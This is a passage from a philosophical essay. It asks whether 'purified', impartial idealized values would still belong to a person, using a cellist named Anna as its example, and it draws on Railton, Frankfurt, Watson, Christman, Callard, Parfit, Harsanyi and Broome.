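Railton's theory already contains a reply to much of this, because it is based on what the improved person would want for the actual one. Shemmer gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. The informed self's appetite for hard problems has little to do with what is good for the labourer, but the informed self can see this and want something more suitable for the labourer. Fumagalli notes that even Sobel, a leading critic, thinks this approach neatly avoids equating the interests of the two selves. Loeb still thinks the informed self would be so different from the actual person that it is hard to see how even his wishes for that person could matter to that person's good.

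The reply looks promising in Anna's case. Her purified self has no special feeling for the daughter, but it knows that the actual Anna does, and it might want her to keep loving the girl and paying the school fees.

Shemmer points out a gap in this reply: people often want others to want things for reasons unrelated to the others' good, as when John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. If an informed self wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self, we would think he had a perverse desire to see his actual self suffer, not that hard work was good for his actual self. The adviser must therefore wish the person well. But a theory that uses the adviser to define well-being cannot simply stipulate this, because wishing someone well means wanting to promote her well-being.

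Purification makes this gap much wider. A merely informed Anna still cares about herself, so we can expect her to feel some goodwill toward the actual Anna she advises. The purified Anna has no special concern for the actual Anna. She will presumably want the actual Anna to want whatever is best for everybody, which may include giving away the school fees without complaint.

A theorist could restore the adviser's special goodwill toward Anna, but then the adviser would no longer be impartial. Or the theorist could ask the adviser only what would be good for Anna. The adviser could answer fairly, as a good doctor might, but her answer would mention Anna's comfort, Anna's daughter and the recording, because how well Anna's life goes depends partly on them. The advice would then bring back the concerns that the purification removed.

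### Explaining the values by steps

Shemmer thinks an adviser should give only advice that the adviser could in principle justify to the actual person, or at least to somebody that person has good reason to trust. Without such a justification, advice becomes an imposition. If someone is about to drink a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin, the advice not to drink it is easy to justify to him, since he can check what is in the glass and would rather not die.

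Other cases are harder, because Shemmer thinks a justification must start from goals that the person has, or should have, and use information that others could verify. Suppose a man has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his informed self has discovered that he prefers vanilla. Shemmer denies that the informed self can offer this discovery as a reason to the man, whose goals do not yet favour vanilla. Sobel would disagree, since he thinks that someone who would love pineapple if he tasted it may well benefit from eating it, even though he does not want it now.

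Shemmer's most troubling example is a man who hates gay people, and whose informed self has spent two weeks stuck on an island with a gay person. The informed self now respects gay people, wants to move to San Francisco, and hopes the original man will change too. Most readers will think the original man would be better off if he changed, but he can only conclude that the island has made his informed self insane. Shemmer admits that his version of Railton's theory cannot explain readers' intuitions about such cases, and he leaves open whether we should give up the theory or the intuitions.

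The purified Anna could easily justify some of her advice by this standard. She could show the actual Anna how the rent had affected her reading of the evidence on rent control, and remind her that she dislikes her own envy. About the daughter, she could say that other children feel pain as keenly and that their parents love them as much. Anna agrees with all of this, but it gives her no reason to stop putting her own child first. Removing that priority fails Shemmer's test, though the example of the island suggests that the test may be too strict.

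A defender of purification could break the change into smaller steps that Anna would understand. She might first meet the families who need the money, then give a little, then come to care what happens to them. People do come to care about strangers this way. However, the steps must do more than bring about the change if the new values are to be hers. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Before reading it, she would call it brainwashing, and afterwards she would say it had shown her a more compelling vision of life. If a value were hers just because she could reach it by intelligible steps, she would already be an egoist before reading the novel.

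Carlsmith finds no clean test for when persuasion is suspect. One test he considers is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. This does not rule out a novel that works because of its content, and it casts doubt on ordinary attachments to a family or a home town, which would have formed just as readily around a different one. It seems reasonable at least to ask whether each step gives Anna something she can recognize as a reason at the time, and whether she could have stopped at that step.

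### Estrangement and moral growth

The defender can also point out that people are often estranged from values they later hold dear. Noggle mentions that someone too impatient to appreciate being a parent may find it immensely rewarding once he overcomes his impatience. Anna at seven would have seen no point in a life of scales and rehearsals, but that did not make such a life permanently foreign to her. Equal love for all children may likewise not be permanently foreign to her just because she is incapable of it now.

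Railton (1984), while arguing for something else, makes a remark that could strengthen this reply. He says that a person can suffer a loss in being alienated from nature without ever having been in communion with it, just as it is a loss never to learn to appreciate music. By analogy, perhaps Anna is missing something by not caring about every child as she does about her own. But a person who has never learned to appreciate music does not already value it. Similarly, even if Anna would be better off with purified values, she would still have to acquire them.

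The reply also supports too many conclusions, because people can grow in many directions. Noggle observes that if he became more spiritual, he might want a life of asceticism and meditation, and if more worldly, he might want to leave philosophy for an M.B.A. Either future self would probably be glad of the change. He blames the habit of treating desires like beliefs. Truth is the same for everyone, so we can correct a person's beliefs by removing whatever is peculiar to her point of view. But a person's good is particular to her, so a theory of it that removed her point of view would defeat its own purpose. He proposes to base the theory on a person's central concerns, those that make her who she is, as distinct from her more peripheral ones.

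This would protect Anna's love for her daughter. Unfortunately, it might also protect the man's hatred in Shemmer's example, since Shemmer stipulates that it reflects his most central desires. We can accept this because alienation is supposed to show whether a value is the person's own. The man should give up his hatred, and he may be happier for it, but that does not mean tolerance was among his values all along.

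### Williams on projects

In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that some projects, which he called ground projects, give a person a reason to go on living at all. He thought it unreasonable to ask someone to give up such a project for the sake of an impartially well-ordered world, because without it she may have no interest in being in that world.

A ground project need not be selfish. Williams pointed out that it may be a struggle for justice or general improvement, and that a person may even be willing to die for it. He also mentioned the Romantic artist, who cares about creating the work himself but not about profiting from it. Anna's plan to record the composer is this kind of project.

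Williams's earlier example of George, from his 1973 critique of utilitarianism, separates projects from self-interest even more clearly. George is an unemployed chemist with a family to support, and he opposes chemical and biological warfare. He can have a well-paid job developing such weapons, and if he refuses, a more zealous man will take it. Utilitarian reasoning seems to favour accepting. Williams objects that this reasoning alienates George from his convictions and so attacks his integrity. George's self-interest also favours accepting, since he needs the money. Removing it would take away one of his motives for accepting the job but would not affect his objection to it.

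Williams's complaint is therefore about the loss of projects, and it does not support someone who merely wants to keep his greed. It also does not show that an impartial person must have nothing to live for. If the purified Anna devoted herself to ending child poverty, that could be her ground project. But the complaint still applies to a theorist who tells the present Anna that she really values ending child poverty and can give up the recording.

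### Which losses would alienate Anna

Railton observed in 1984 that how troubling alienation is depends on what a person loses, and Anna's five attitudes differ a good deal in this respect. Losing her opinion of rent control would probably not alienate her, provided she lost it because of arguments about tenants and repairs. She might be annoyed at the cost, but she would recognize the standard of justice that had gone against her. Losing the rivalry would mostly be a relief, but if the rivalry also drives her to practise, she might end up with less shame and a duller life.

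Her wish for comfort is harder to classify. She could recognize herself in an Anna who worried less about money and gave more away. But she would find it strange to care no more about her own cold room than about a stranger's. She would probably still have a reason to get up in the morning, unless she also gave up the few hours of quiet she needed to play. Losing her wish for comfort would alienate her somewhat, and more so the more of it the theorist removed.

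The recording is a clearer case. Anna already has the purified wish that somebody record the composer, and she would be pleased to see it come true. But she would not go to the archive on a wet Sunday or practice a difficult passage until midnight for that wish alone. If a helper arranged for a better cellist to make the recording and told Anna that she now had what she wanted, the helper would have satisfied the part of her wish that had least to do with her life.

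Losing her special love for her daughter would alienate her most. A good argument might convince her that she should spend a good deal less on the girl and more on other people's children, but she would still be a mother deciding how much she may do for her own child. If she were told that her daughter was simply one child among many in her purified values, she could understand the words and see why somebody might admire the attitude, but she would not recognize it as hers.

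## Authenticity: whether the person is the author of the purified values

A drug could determine whether Anna recognizes a value as hers. Suppose somebody slipped her a pill that made her care about all children equally. She might look at a photograph of her daughter and see nothing strange in caring about her no more than about any other child. She would no longer be alienated from the purified values, but few people would say that she had arrived at them. So it seems to matter what part a person plays in acquiring a value, or at least in keeping it. Philosophers have studied this mostly in connection with free will and autonomy, and three of their accounts bear on Anna's case.

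### The desire she wants to be moved by

Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something. A person's will, in Frankfurt's sense, is the first-order desire that actually moves her to act. She has a second-order desire when she wants to have, or not to have, a certain desire, and a second-order volition when she wants a certain desire to be her will. Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who would like to feel his patients' craving for a drug, to understand them better, but who has no wish to take it.

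Frankfurt explains ownership by comparing three addicts. The first hates his addiction and always loses his fight against it. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, but he wants the second desire to win. By forming this volition, he makes that desire "more truly his own" and withdraws from the other. The second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same cravings but doesn't care which of his desires wins. The third is delighted with his addiction and would renew it if it faded. He could not resist the drug if he tried, but Frankfurt thinks he has made the desire for it his own.

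Anna's wish to outrank her colleague makes her like the first addict, though with less at stake. She does not want this wish to move her, so it is not fully hers even on days when she acts on it. She is more like the third addict in her feeling for her daughter. She probably could not stop putting her daughter first, and she would be horrified if the feeling faded.

Frankfurt adds that second-order volitions need not rest on moral grounds, or on any serious thought. If Anna were proud of her rivalry and wanted it to drive her, the rivalry would be as much her own as her love is. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objects that second-order volitions are only more desires, and that a person could be a wanton about those too. Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment leaves no further question to ask. Watson replies that this either cuts off the series of higher-order desires arbitrarily or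 shows that the commitment makes a desire the person's own, rather than the desire's order.

### What she would defend in a cool moment

Watson bases ownership on what a person values, which he distinguishes from what the person desires. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath without seeing even slight merit in doing so. A desire can also persist for years without the person valuing its object. Watson contrasts a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the devil's work with a celibate who thinks sex is worthwhile but a life without it is better. Only the celibate thinks he is giving up something of value.

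For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", define a good, fulfilling and defensible life. These values make up her standpoint and, together with her factual beliefs, produce her judgments about what to do, all things considered. She can reject some of these values only on the basis of others that she keeps, and if she rejected them all at once, she would lose her identity as an agent.

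On calm reflection, Anna would probably say that playing as well as she can is part of a good life for her, but finishing above one particular cellist is not. Her desire to beat that cellist is then one she does not value. If she thinks the desire improves her playing, she is more like the celibate, and she would be worse off without it in some way, even by her own standards.

Anna's care for her daughter is harder to classify, because much of it is feeling, and she never reached it by judging that it was good. Watson allows for this. People value eating partly because they get hungry, but they also value having the appetite, and most would be sorry if tasteless capsules replaced both the food and the hunger. Anna similarly thinks it good that she looks after her daughter out of love. A theorist who left her paying the school fees from a general sense of duty would remove something she values.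 He might fairly remove a few habits of guilt, such as her discomfort at hiring a babysitter, since Watson points out that a person can feel such things purely because of her upbringing, without judging that anything is wrong.

Noggle thinks that Watson's distinction between valuing and merely desiring is really one between a person's core and peripheral motives. He also expects second-order desires to take their content from the core, and when they don't, he sides with the core. This could count against removing the rivalry. If Anna has practised for thirty years mainly to beat other people, and has built her friendships and working week around doing so, the rivalry may be more central to who she is than her wish to be without it. Frankfurt would say that she has withdrawn from the rivalry, but Noggle could say that she has not yet faced how much of who she is depends on it.

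### What she would reject if she knew its history

Frankfurt's and Watson's accounts both concern how a person's attitudes are arranged now. Watson concedes in his introduction to the anthology that neither account covers how those attitudes arose. The state conditions the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* to be content, yet there might be nothing wrong with their second-order volitions.

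John Christman's "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991) counts a person as autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must also not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Christman does not require Anna to have chosen the desire, which is sensible because nobody chooses her first values. In *Preference-Formation and Personal Good*, Rosati (2006) discusses how parents shape their children's preferences, aiming to raise happy and autonomous adults. If Anna had to disown whatever her parents gave her, she would have very little left on which to base any other choice.

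Suppose Anna's rivalry began at the conservatory, where a teacher pinned a weekly ranking to the door and told each student what the others had said about her. Anna would be angry to realize the rivalry came from this, and would have resisted it had she seen what was happening, so it fails Christman's test. But her care for her daughter came from hormones, broken nights and years of packing lunches. She could read a full account of the biology, including that she would have loved another baby just as much, and not want to give up any of that care.

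### The same Anna by three routes

On all three accounts, Anna's care can therefore count as her own, and it can still be hers without the rivalry. The accounts differ more when someone else changes her.

Suppose Anna no longer favours herself. She gives her own comfort, income and standing the same weight as anybody else's, and when Ben's boiler fails in January, she lends him her only heater. She still loves her daughter as much as she did. In one version, she becomes this person through twenty years of chosen effort, starting at forty. In another, a doctor puts a drug in her tea without asking, and she is like this the next morning. In the last, she does not change, but a trustee acts on a computer's report of what she would value without her self-preference.

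On Frankfurt's account, the new values are Anna's in both of the first two versions, as long as the new Anna wants to be moved by them. In a note, he considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted. He thinks both people may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people may be fully responsible for a light's coming on if each flicks a switch that would have been enough. Responsibility for an action is not the same as authorship of a value, but Frankfurt's definition of identification doesn't rule out desires that another person planted.

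On Watson's account, whether the resulting values are her own depends on what the drug changes. If it changes only her feelings, she stops reaching for the better chair but still thinks, in a cool moment, that a decent life includes looking after oneself. The doctor has then set her motives against her values. If the drug also changes what she would defend in a cool moment, Watson's definition gives no ground for calling the new values foreign.

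If Anna applies Christman's test the day before she is given the drug, the test rules the drug out. The day after, she may read the doctor's notes and thank him. A drug that left her too foggy to reflect would fail for that reason alone, but one that changed only her concerns and kept her reasoning sharp could pass. Christman's wording favours her earlier judgement, since a person can resist the development of a desire only while it is developing. That seems right, because the doctor should have asked her before giving her the drug.

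### Twenty years of effort

Even the chosen effort raises a puzzle. If Anna at forty already gives herself no special weight, she has nothing to work toward. If she does favour herself, it is unclear why she would begin, or how the result could express anything she cares about. Agnes Callard addresses this in *Aspiration: The Agency of Becoming* (2018), which describes an aspirant as someone who works to acquire a value that she so far grasps only dimly. The aspirant acts for what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which include recognising that she does not yet appreciate the value properly. A student who takes a class to learn to love classical music may have to promise himself a treat for staying awake to the end of a symphony, but he is also trying to hear something that he knows is in the music but can't hear yet.

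Callard thinks that the earlier self works to acquire the new values, while the later self sets the standard for that work. Anna can therefore be the author of values that she did not hold when she started. Perhaps a burst pipe in Ben's flat makes her notice how quickly she worked out what she stood to lose, and she doesn't like it. She starts returning his calls the same day, then joins the board of a hostel, at first partly to feel like a decent person. Ten years later, she cares what happens to the residents. She has argued with them, been wrong about some of them, and given up one plan because it was making her sanctimonious.

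This history also answers part of Noggle's worry about large changes. He thinks that if he became a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi he would still be the same physical being, but would have lost his integrity, meaning the concerns that make him who he is. Yet he accepts that people remake themselves, and borrows a comparison with a crew rebuilding their ship at sea. At each point, a person who is questioning one commitment uses her other commitments as standards for changing it. Anna's fairness and her affection for a few residents can support each step, though the total change is large.

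Choosing to make an effort does not make her the author of everything that results from it. Suppose she spent so many evenings at the hostel that she hardly saw her daughter, and her love for the girl faded into general goodwill. She chose the evenings, but the loss was a side effect, like a drummer's deafness, and she is its author only in the sense that her choices caused it. It would also matter if her family had shamed her into being selfless from the start.

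### A drug she did not ask for

Philosophers who debate moral enhancement, the use of drugs or other technology to improve people's motives, often ask whether it would change who somebody is. In "Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity" (2005), David DeGrazia argued that this question confuses two kinds of identity. Numerical identity means being the same individual over time. The drug in the tea does not threaten it, because the woman who wakes up still has Anna's body and memories. Narrative identity is a person's own sense of who she is and how her life fits together, which the drug could certainly disturb. But DeGrazia thinks a person can also change her narrative identity on purpose, and that the result can be authentic if she undertakes the change autonomously.

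On this reasoning, Anna could justifiably take a drug she asked for. Five years into her effort, she might want one to dull her envy while she learned to live without envy, and use the drug as she once used a metronome. Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer reach a related conclusion in "Moral Enhancement: Do Means Matter Morally?" (2015). They think the difference between direct brain intervention and indirect methods such as education matters only so far as it reflects whether the person takes an active part, because passive interventions are more likely to compromise her autonomy and disrupt her identity. A slow process can be passive too. If Anna had spent her twenty years in a sect that woke her at night and praised her for every possession she gave away, the time spent would not make the resulting values more her own.

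John Harris raises a different objection in "Moral Enhancement and Freedom" (2011). He warns that an intervention that made it impossible to act badly would take away the freedom to fall, a phrase that alludes to Milton, and with it the virtue of not falling. This does not quite fit the drug in the tea, since Anna can still keep the heater for herself afterwards, though she sees no special reason to. Harris's preference for education and reasoning fits better, because the doctor bypassed her reasoning altogether.

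The drugged Anna may come to own her values. By the time she is sixty, she will have spent two decades acting on them, defending them to friends and correcting them where they led to silly results. It would be odd to insist that they still belonged to the doctor, when nobody says that values learned from parents still belong to the parents. But her later ownership does not justify what he did, because when he dosed the tea, he could not truthfully have said that he was acting on her values.

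### A process that never happened

In the version with the computer, Anna still favours herself, and the trustee has only a report. The reported values are not hers on any of the three accounts. She has no volition in favour of them and would not defend them in a cool moment. Christman's test does not apply, because she has developed no attitude whose history she could examine.

The trustee might reply that people often act on choices that nobody made, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious woman because she would consent if she could. But her hypothetical consent counts because it applies her existing desire to live to a situation she doesn't know she is in, as with Fred and box B. The computer has instead removed one of Anna's concerns and worked with the rest, and what she would want after the removal cannot by itself justify the removal.

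A more thorough computer simulation could cover the whole twenty years, including the burst pipe. The simulated Anna would then make the effort, so if anyone were the author of the resulting values, it would be she and not the actual Anna. Similarly, suppose a computer predicted, note for note, how Anna would play the neglected composer after ten more years of practice. The result would be in her style and she could learn a great deal from it, but she could not honestly release it as her performance.

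A simulation could also follow more than one history. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith describes how much a real life depends on accident. In his example, someone meets a woman who admires the Stoics, follows her to Delaware for her medical training, and ends up reading Seneca and making friends with libertarians. Anna's twenty years might lead to the hostel or to a wine society, depending on who sat next to her at dinner. If she lives through one of these histories, she can respond to the accidents as they happen, but a programmer who picks one for her, or averages them, makes a decision she never had the chance to make.

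The computer's report may still be worth reading. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghost version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and see what his actions do to other people. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He trusts it partly because it is not much cleverer than he is, and he starts to lose that trust as he imagines it building whole civilizations and becoming incomprehensible. He treats the ghost as an adviser whose authority he can accept or refuse. Anna could treat the report the same way, and if it persuaded her to care less about her own comfort, she would be the author of that change from then on.

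### Losing self-concern by learning something

Anna might also lose some of her self-interest because she learns that it rested on a mistake. Derek Parfit thought much of people's concern for their own future rests on a false picture of what a person is. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argues that a person's survival consists only in certain physical and psychological connections, and that there is no deep further fact about whether some future person will be the same person.

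In his best-known argument, Parfit imagines surgeons dividing a man's brain and transplanting each half into the body of one of his identical brothers. Two people wake up, each with the man's character and apparent memories. They cannot both be him, since they are two different people, and there is no good reason to pick one. Yet his relation to each contains everything that ordinary survival would, so it would be a mistake to think the operation as bad as death. Parfit concludes that what matters is psychological connection, such as memory, intention and character, rather than identity. Much of this connection comes in degrees and weakens over the years. He reports that when he came to believe this, he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people.

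If Anna followed this argument and came to worry less about a comfortable old age, she would have lost her concern the way Fred loses his wish for box A when he learns where the diamond is. Nobody would have deleted it. All three accounts can accept a change that happens this way. Anna wants to be moved by concerns that fit the facts, she would defend the change when calm, and if she looked back at how it happened, she would find an argument she still thinks is sound.

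The argument does not make Anna impartial, though. It applies to her concern for herself in thirty years, but hardly to her wish for a warm room tonight. Her love for her daughter never depended on some deep fact about Anna's identity either. If her connection with her future self is only a matter of degree, her daughter, who shares her memories and some of her plans, may even seem closer to her than an old woman she can barely imagine.

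If Parfit's view is false and Anna lost her self-concern by accepting it, she is in the same position as Fred when he asks for box A. She is in a good sense the author of her new values, because she reached them by her own thinking, but they rest on an error. Someone who wanted to help her should point out the error, and a fully informed Anna might go back to saving for her old age. She might also decide that she likes being less anxious about herself and keep the new values for that reason, in which case they would not depend on a theory of identity.

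Parfit could also be right about persons but wrong about how accepting his view would affect self-concern. Mark Johnston argued in "Human Concerns without Superlative Selves" (1997) that ordinary self-concern never depended on believing in a deep further fact, so losing the belief need not undermine the concern. Some evidence suggests that people can reject the belief and keep the concern. In "Death and the Self" (2018), Shaun Nichols, Nina Strohminger and colleagues found that Tibetan Buddhist monks, whose tradition denies a lasting self, were more afraid of death than other people in the study. They were also less willing to give up some of their remaining life so that a stranger could live longer. Parfit was arguing about what it is rational to care about, so this does not refute him. But a theorist cannot assume that Anna's self-interest would disappear if she knew the truth about herself,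 especially when philosophers still disagree about what that truth is.

### Why her approval afterwards proves little

Once Anna has stopped favouring herself, she will probably approve of whatever made her stop. Her approval is weak evidence that the values are hers, for the same reason that the approval of Carlsmith's brainwashed paperclip maximizer for its own brainwashing proves little. If the doctor had given her the opposite drug, one that made her care for nobody but herself, she would have approved of that too and dismissed her earlier concern for others as sentimentality.

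In a less sinister example from Carlsmith, people who spend time in bliss-inducing machines regularly come to see that time as the highest good. Their brains receive a very strong reward, but it is the same kind of reward that travel or romantic love gives. He asks whether they have become contented addicts or have discovered how good the experience is, a question their contentment does not settle.

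One might instead require approval before the change. This would rule out the drug in the tea and allow the one that Anna requests. But she could agree to the bliss machine out of curiosity, without understanding what it would do to her. The requirement would also exclude some changes that people are right to be glad of, since few seven-year-olds would agree to a decade of music practice. Requiring approval both before and after is safer, but it still depends on how well Anna understood the change beforehand.

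It is more useful to ask whether the process could have led to disapproval. The drug guaranteed Anna's thanks. Over twenty years of effort, she had many chances to get bored with the hostel, to resent Ben, or to decide that she had been happier when she looked after herself, and she did drop one plan. Her approval after those years carries more weight because she could have come to disapprove. That possibility also partly addresses a difficulty in Callard's account, where the later self sets the standard and might otherwise seem to be simply approving of herself.

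Another repair uses Watson's point that a person can judge one part of her standpoint only from another. If the drug changed only Anna's self-preference, her honesty, her musical judgment and her love for her daughter are intact. She can use them to judge whether never putting herself first has made her a better mother and musician, and the drug has not fixed the answer. She may find that she now turns down rehearsals whenever a stranger wants her evening, and that her playing is suffering. The more a purification removes, the less she has left to judge it by. If the drug had also made her love her daughter no more than she loves anyone else, and removed her plan for the recording, Anna would have almost nothing of her old self to judge from, and we could learn very little from her approval.

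## Whether purified values still differ from person to person

If purifying their values left Anna and Ben with almost nothing of their old selves, the two could end up valuing exactly the same things. This worry underlies the charge that purification replaces a person with a generic impartial agent. Simple algebra makes the charge more precise by separating the parts of Anna's values that a theorist could remove.

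### Anna's and Ben's values as a formula

Let V_i(x) stand for how much a person i values an option x, and suppose that

V_i(x) = Σ_j w_ij·u_j(x) + p_i(x).

Here u_j(x) is person j's welfare under option x, and w_ij is the weight that i gives to j's welfare. We multiply each person's welfare, including i's own, by its weight and add up the results. The last term, p_i(x), covers i's ideals and projects, which can make an option better or worse in her eyes apart from anyone's welfare. In this formula, greed is a high weight on oneself, and love of a daughter is a high weight on the daughter. Nobody actually thinks in such exact numbers, and the formula requires that we can compare one person's welfare with another's.

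Suppose a city can afford only one of two grants. Option x funds the orchestra Anna plays in, and gives Anna a welfare of 4, Ben 1 and a stranger 2. Option y funds a nature reserve that Ben looks after, and gives Anna 1, Ben 4 and the stranger 2. Anna and Ben each weight their own welfare at 5 and everyone else's at 1. Anna also adds 3 points to x because she thinks it matters that the city has good music, and Ben adds 3 to y because he thinks it matters that the marsh stays wild. These points are separate from the pleasure they take in music or marshes, which their welfare scores already include.

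Anna's score for the orchestra is 5×4 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 26, and her score for the reserve is 5×1 + 4 + 2 = 11. Ben's scores are the reverse. The table shows what happens as a theorist removes more.

| Stage | Anna, orchestra | Anna, reserve | Ben, orchestra | Ben, reserve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As they are | 26 | 11 | 11 | 26 |
| Self-weight cut from 5 to 1 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Ideals removed as well | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

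Once the self-weight is removed, Anna and Ben no longer favour themselves, but they still disagree. If their ideals are removed too, each simply adds up everyone's welfare. The index i then drops out of the formula, so a reader could not tell whether it described Anna or Ben. The objection that purification replaces a person's values is therefore true when it removes both the self-weight and the ideals, but not when it removes only the self-weight.

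Anna originally preferred the orchestra by 15 points. Her extra concern for herself accounts for 12 of these and her ideal for the other 3, so self-interest caused most of her quarrel with Ben. But we learn little about Anna in particular from her self-interest, since Ben favours himself to the same degree. Two complete egoists could be alike in every respect except whom they favour. We learn much more about what sort of person Anna is from the 3 points for music, which she can keep without any special concern for herself.

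Partial concern is similar. If Ben has a son, he and Anna might both follow the rule that parents give their own child a weight of 5 and other children a weight of 1. Anna would then give the highest weight to her daughter, and Ben to his son. A theorist who wants to remove this difference has to change the weights, because it can remain even when both parents accept the same principle.

Anna's plan to record the composer also belongs in p_i. If a theorist applied Firth's definition of a disinterested observer to this plan, Anna might still care that neglected music of a certain quality finds listeners, while Ben cares about wetlands. These ideals don't refer to the people who hold them, so Anna and Ben could still differ even if both were strictly impartial. To make their values identical, the theorist must also remove ideals that few people would call self-interested, and he needs a reason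 to do so.

### Harsanyi's impartial observer

In the economist John Harsanyi's theory, such ideals do not count separately. In 1955 he distinguished a person's "subjective" preferences from her "ethical" ones, which she has when she judges from an impersonal point of view. Mongin (2001) reconstructs the argument in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*. To form an ethical preference between the orchestra and the reserve, Anna imagines that she has an equal chance of being anyone in the society, with that person's tastes, attitudes and income. Harsanyi then applies the standard theory of rational choice under risk and concludes that she should choose whichever option gives people the highest average utility.

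In the example, the average for both grants is 7/3, which is the last row of the table divided by three. Anna's love of music still counts, but only because it affects how satisfied she would be. It no longer gives the person making the judgment a reason of her own to want music in the town.

Harsanyi thought one person could have both sorts of preference. Anna can conclude that the two grants are equally good from an impersonal point of view and still hope that the orchestra wins. His distinction therefore doesn't replace Anna with a different person, unless a theorist also claims that her ethical preferences are what she really values and that her other preferences don't count.

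The economist William Vickrey had suggested something similar in 1945, but the only thing his chooser doesn't know is his place in the income distribution, and he keeps his own tastes. Mongin doubts that this is impartial enough to support a moral judgment. He thinks the observer should weigh his own interests as he would another person's. Vickrey gets a single formula for everybody only by assuming that everybody has the same attitude to risk, but Mongin points out that these attitudes vary and that there seems to be no reason why they shouldn't.

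Harsanyi avoids that assumption but needs another, that his observer can compare being Anna with an orchestra to being Ben with a reserve. Economists call a preference between such combinations of circumstances and personal characteristics an extended preference. These comparisons can be demanding. In an example from Amartya Sen, someone has to decide whether it is worse to be a devout Muslim who eats pork or a devout Hindu who eats beef, and on one reading must do so while taking on each one's religious convictions.

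If Anna and Ben make these comparisons differently, two impartial observers can disagree. Suppose Ben accepts that Anna would be better off with the orchestra, but rates her welfare in that case at 3, while she rates it at 4. His total is then 6 for the orchestra and 7 for the reserve. He has given everybody equal weight and set aside his love of the marsh, yet he favours the reserve while Anna is indifferent. Mongin proves that without the assumption of shared extended preferences, Harsanyi's argument yields only what he calls the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem. Each observer averages everybody's utility as that observer measures it, so the averages again need the index i.

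Mongin also questions the equal chances. He interprets impartiality in this argument as ignorance of who one will be, and someone can be ignorant without thinking every possibility equally likely. In his preferred version, each observer has his own probabilities. If Anna thought she was more likely to find herself in a musician's place than in a birdwatcher's, she would give musicians' welfare more weight. This is a rather strange kind of impartiality, since most people take impartiality to mean treating everyone equally. Harsanyi's observers will all do that only if he requires them to use equal chances.

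### Broome's objection

Harsanyi argued that extended preferences must be the same for everyone. He started from the fact that preferences have causes. Anna loves music because of her temperament, her lessons and the cello she heard at age eight, and Ben would love it too if all the same causes had acted on him. In principle, then, one psychological law predicts each person's preferences from everything that influences them. Harsanyi then included those causes in what people compare. The comparison between an orchestra and a reserve becomes one between an orchestra for someone with Anna's history and a reserve for someone with Ben's. Nothing that could make Anna and Ben differ seems to remain outside the comparison, so they should agree.

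The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm made a similar argument and said the resulting preference describes the tastes and needs of a society's "representative individual". This individual sounds much like the generic agent that critics of purification have in mind. Rawls objected in "Social Unity and Primary Goods" (1982) that people who shared such a preference would be "bare persons", willing to abandon any conviction or loyalty if a different life promised more satisfaction.

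Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that the agreement does not follow in the first place. In his example, somebody likes both comfort and excitement, and cares more about comfort as she gets older. At age t, her preferences fit the function

U = (t/100)·log c + (1 − t/100)·log e,

where c is the amount of comfort and e the amount of excitement. Take 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement, with logarithms to base 10. U is 1.5 when she is fifty and 1.8 when she is eighty, which might suggest that she likes being old. But if we divide the function by t/100, it still describes exactly the same preferences between comfort and excitement at every age, and the result now falls from 3 to 2.25. The numbers therefore tell us nothing about whether she likes being old. Her age is a cause of her preferences, and the function does not describe her preferences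 about age.

Broome thinks the same mistake undermines Harsanyi's argument. One function can cover everybody, but it describes many different rankings, one for each set of causes. It is like a catalogue that lists what Anna prefers and what Ben prefers, which can be the same for everybody without giving Anna and Ben a preference in common.

Broome prefers being an academic, with an academic's character and pay, to being a financial adviser with an adviser's character and pay. He expects an adviser to prefer the opposite. He knows that as an adviser he would not value knowledge as he does, but he compares the two lives by the values he has now. Anna can likewise imagine being Ben, bored by concerts and happy in rubber boots, and think his life less worthwhile than hers. Ben may think the same about her life, even if each understands what the other's is like.

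Mongin reaches a similar conclusion by separating predictions from preferences. With enough knowledge of psychology, everybody could predict that the reserve would satisfy Ben more than the orchestra would satisfy Anna, but it doesn't follow that anybody prefers being Ben with his reserve. Mongin adapts a fable by La Fontaine in which a banker and a shoemaker understand each other's lives perfectly, yet the banker would like to be poor and lighthearted like the shoemaker, while the shoemaker would like to be rich and worried like the banker.

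Broome finds a second argument mixed in with Harsanyi's first. If Anna took on every one of Ben's characteristics, nothing of her own personality would remain, so that life would be exactly as good for her as it is for Ben. Everyone should therefore agree on which of two lives is better, and rational, well-informed people will prefer the better one. Broome rejects only this last step. He thinks life contains different sorts of goods and that no objective scale ranks every quantity of one against every quantity of another. He values adding to knowledge, the adviser values an opulent life, and he doubts that either is irrational or misinformed.

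If he is right, more facts and better logic may never make Anna's and Ben's ideals agree, and a theorist who ends up with identical values has probably changed them in some other way. Broome suspects that people who expect agreement assume that only one thing, such as happiness, makes a life good. Someone who believes this can say that Anna's 3 points for music were always a mistake, as Fred's preference for box A was. That would be a reason to remove the points, but it depends on a controversial theory of value, which Anna may not accept even after hearing the arguments for it.

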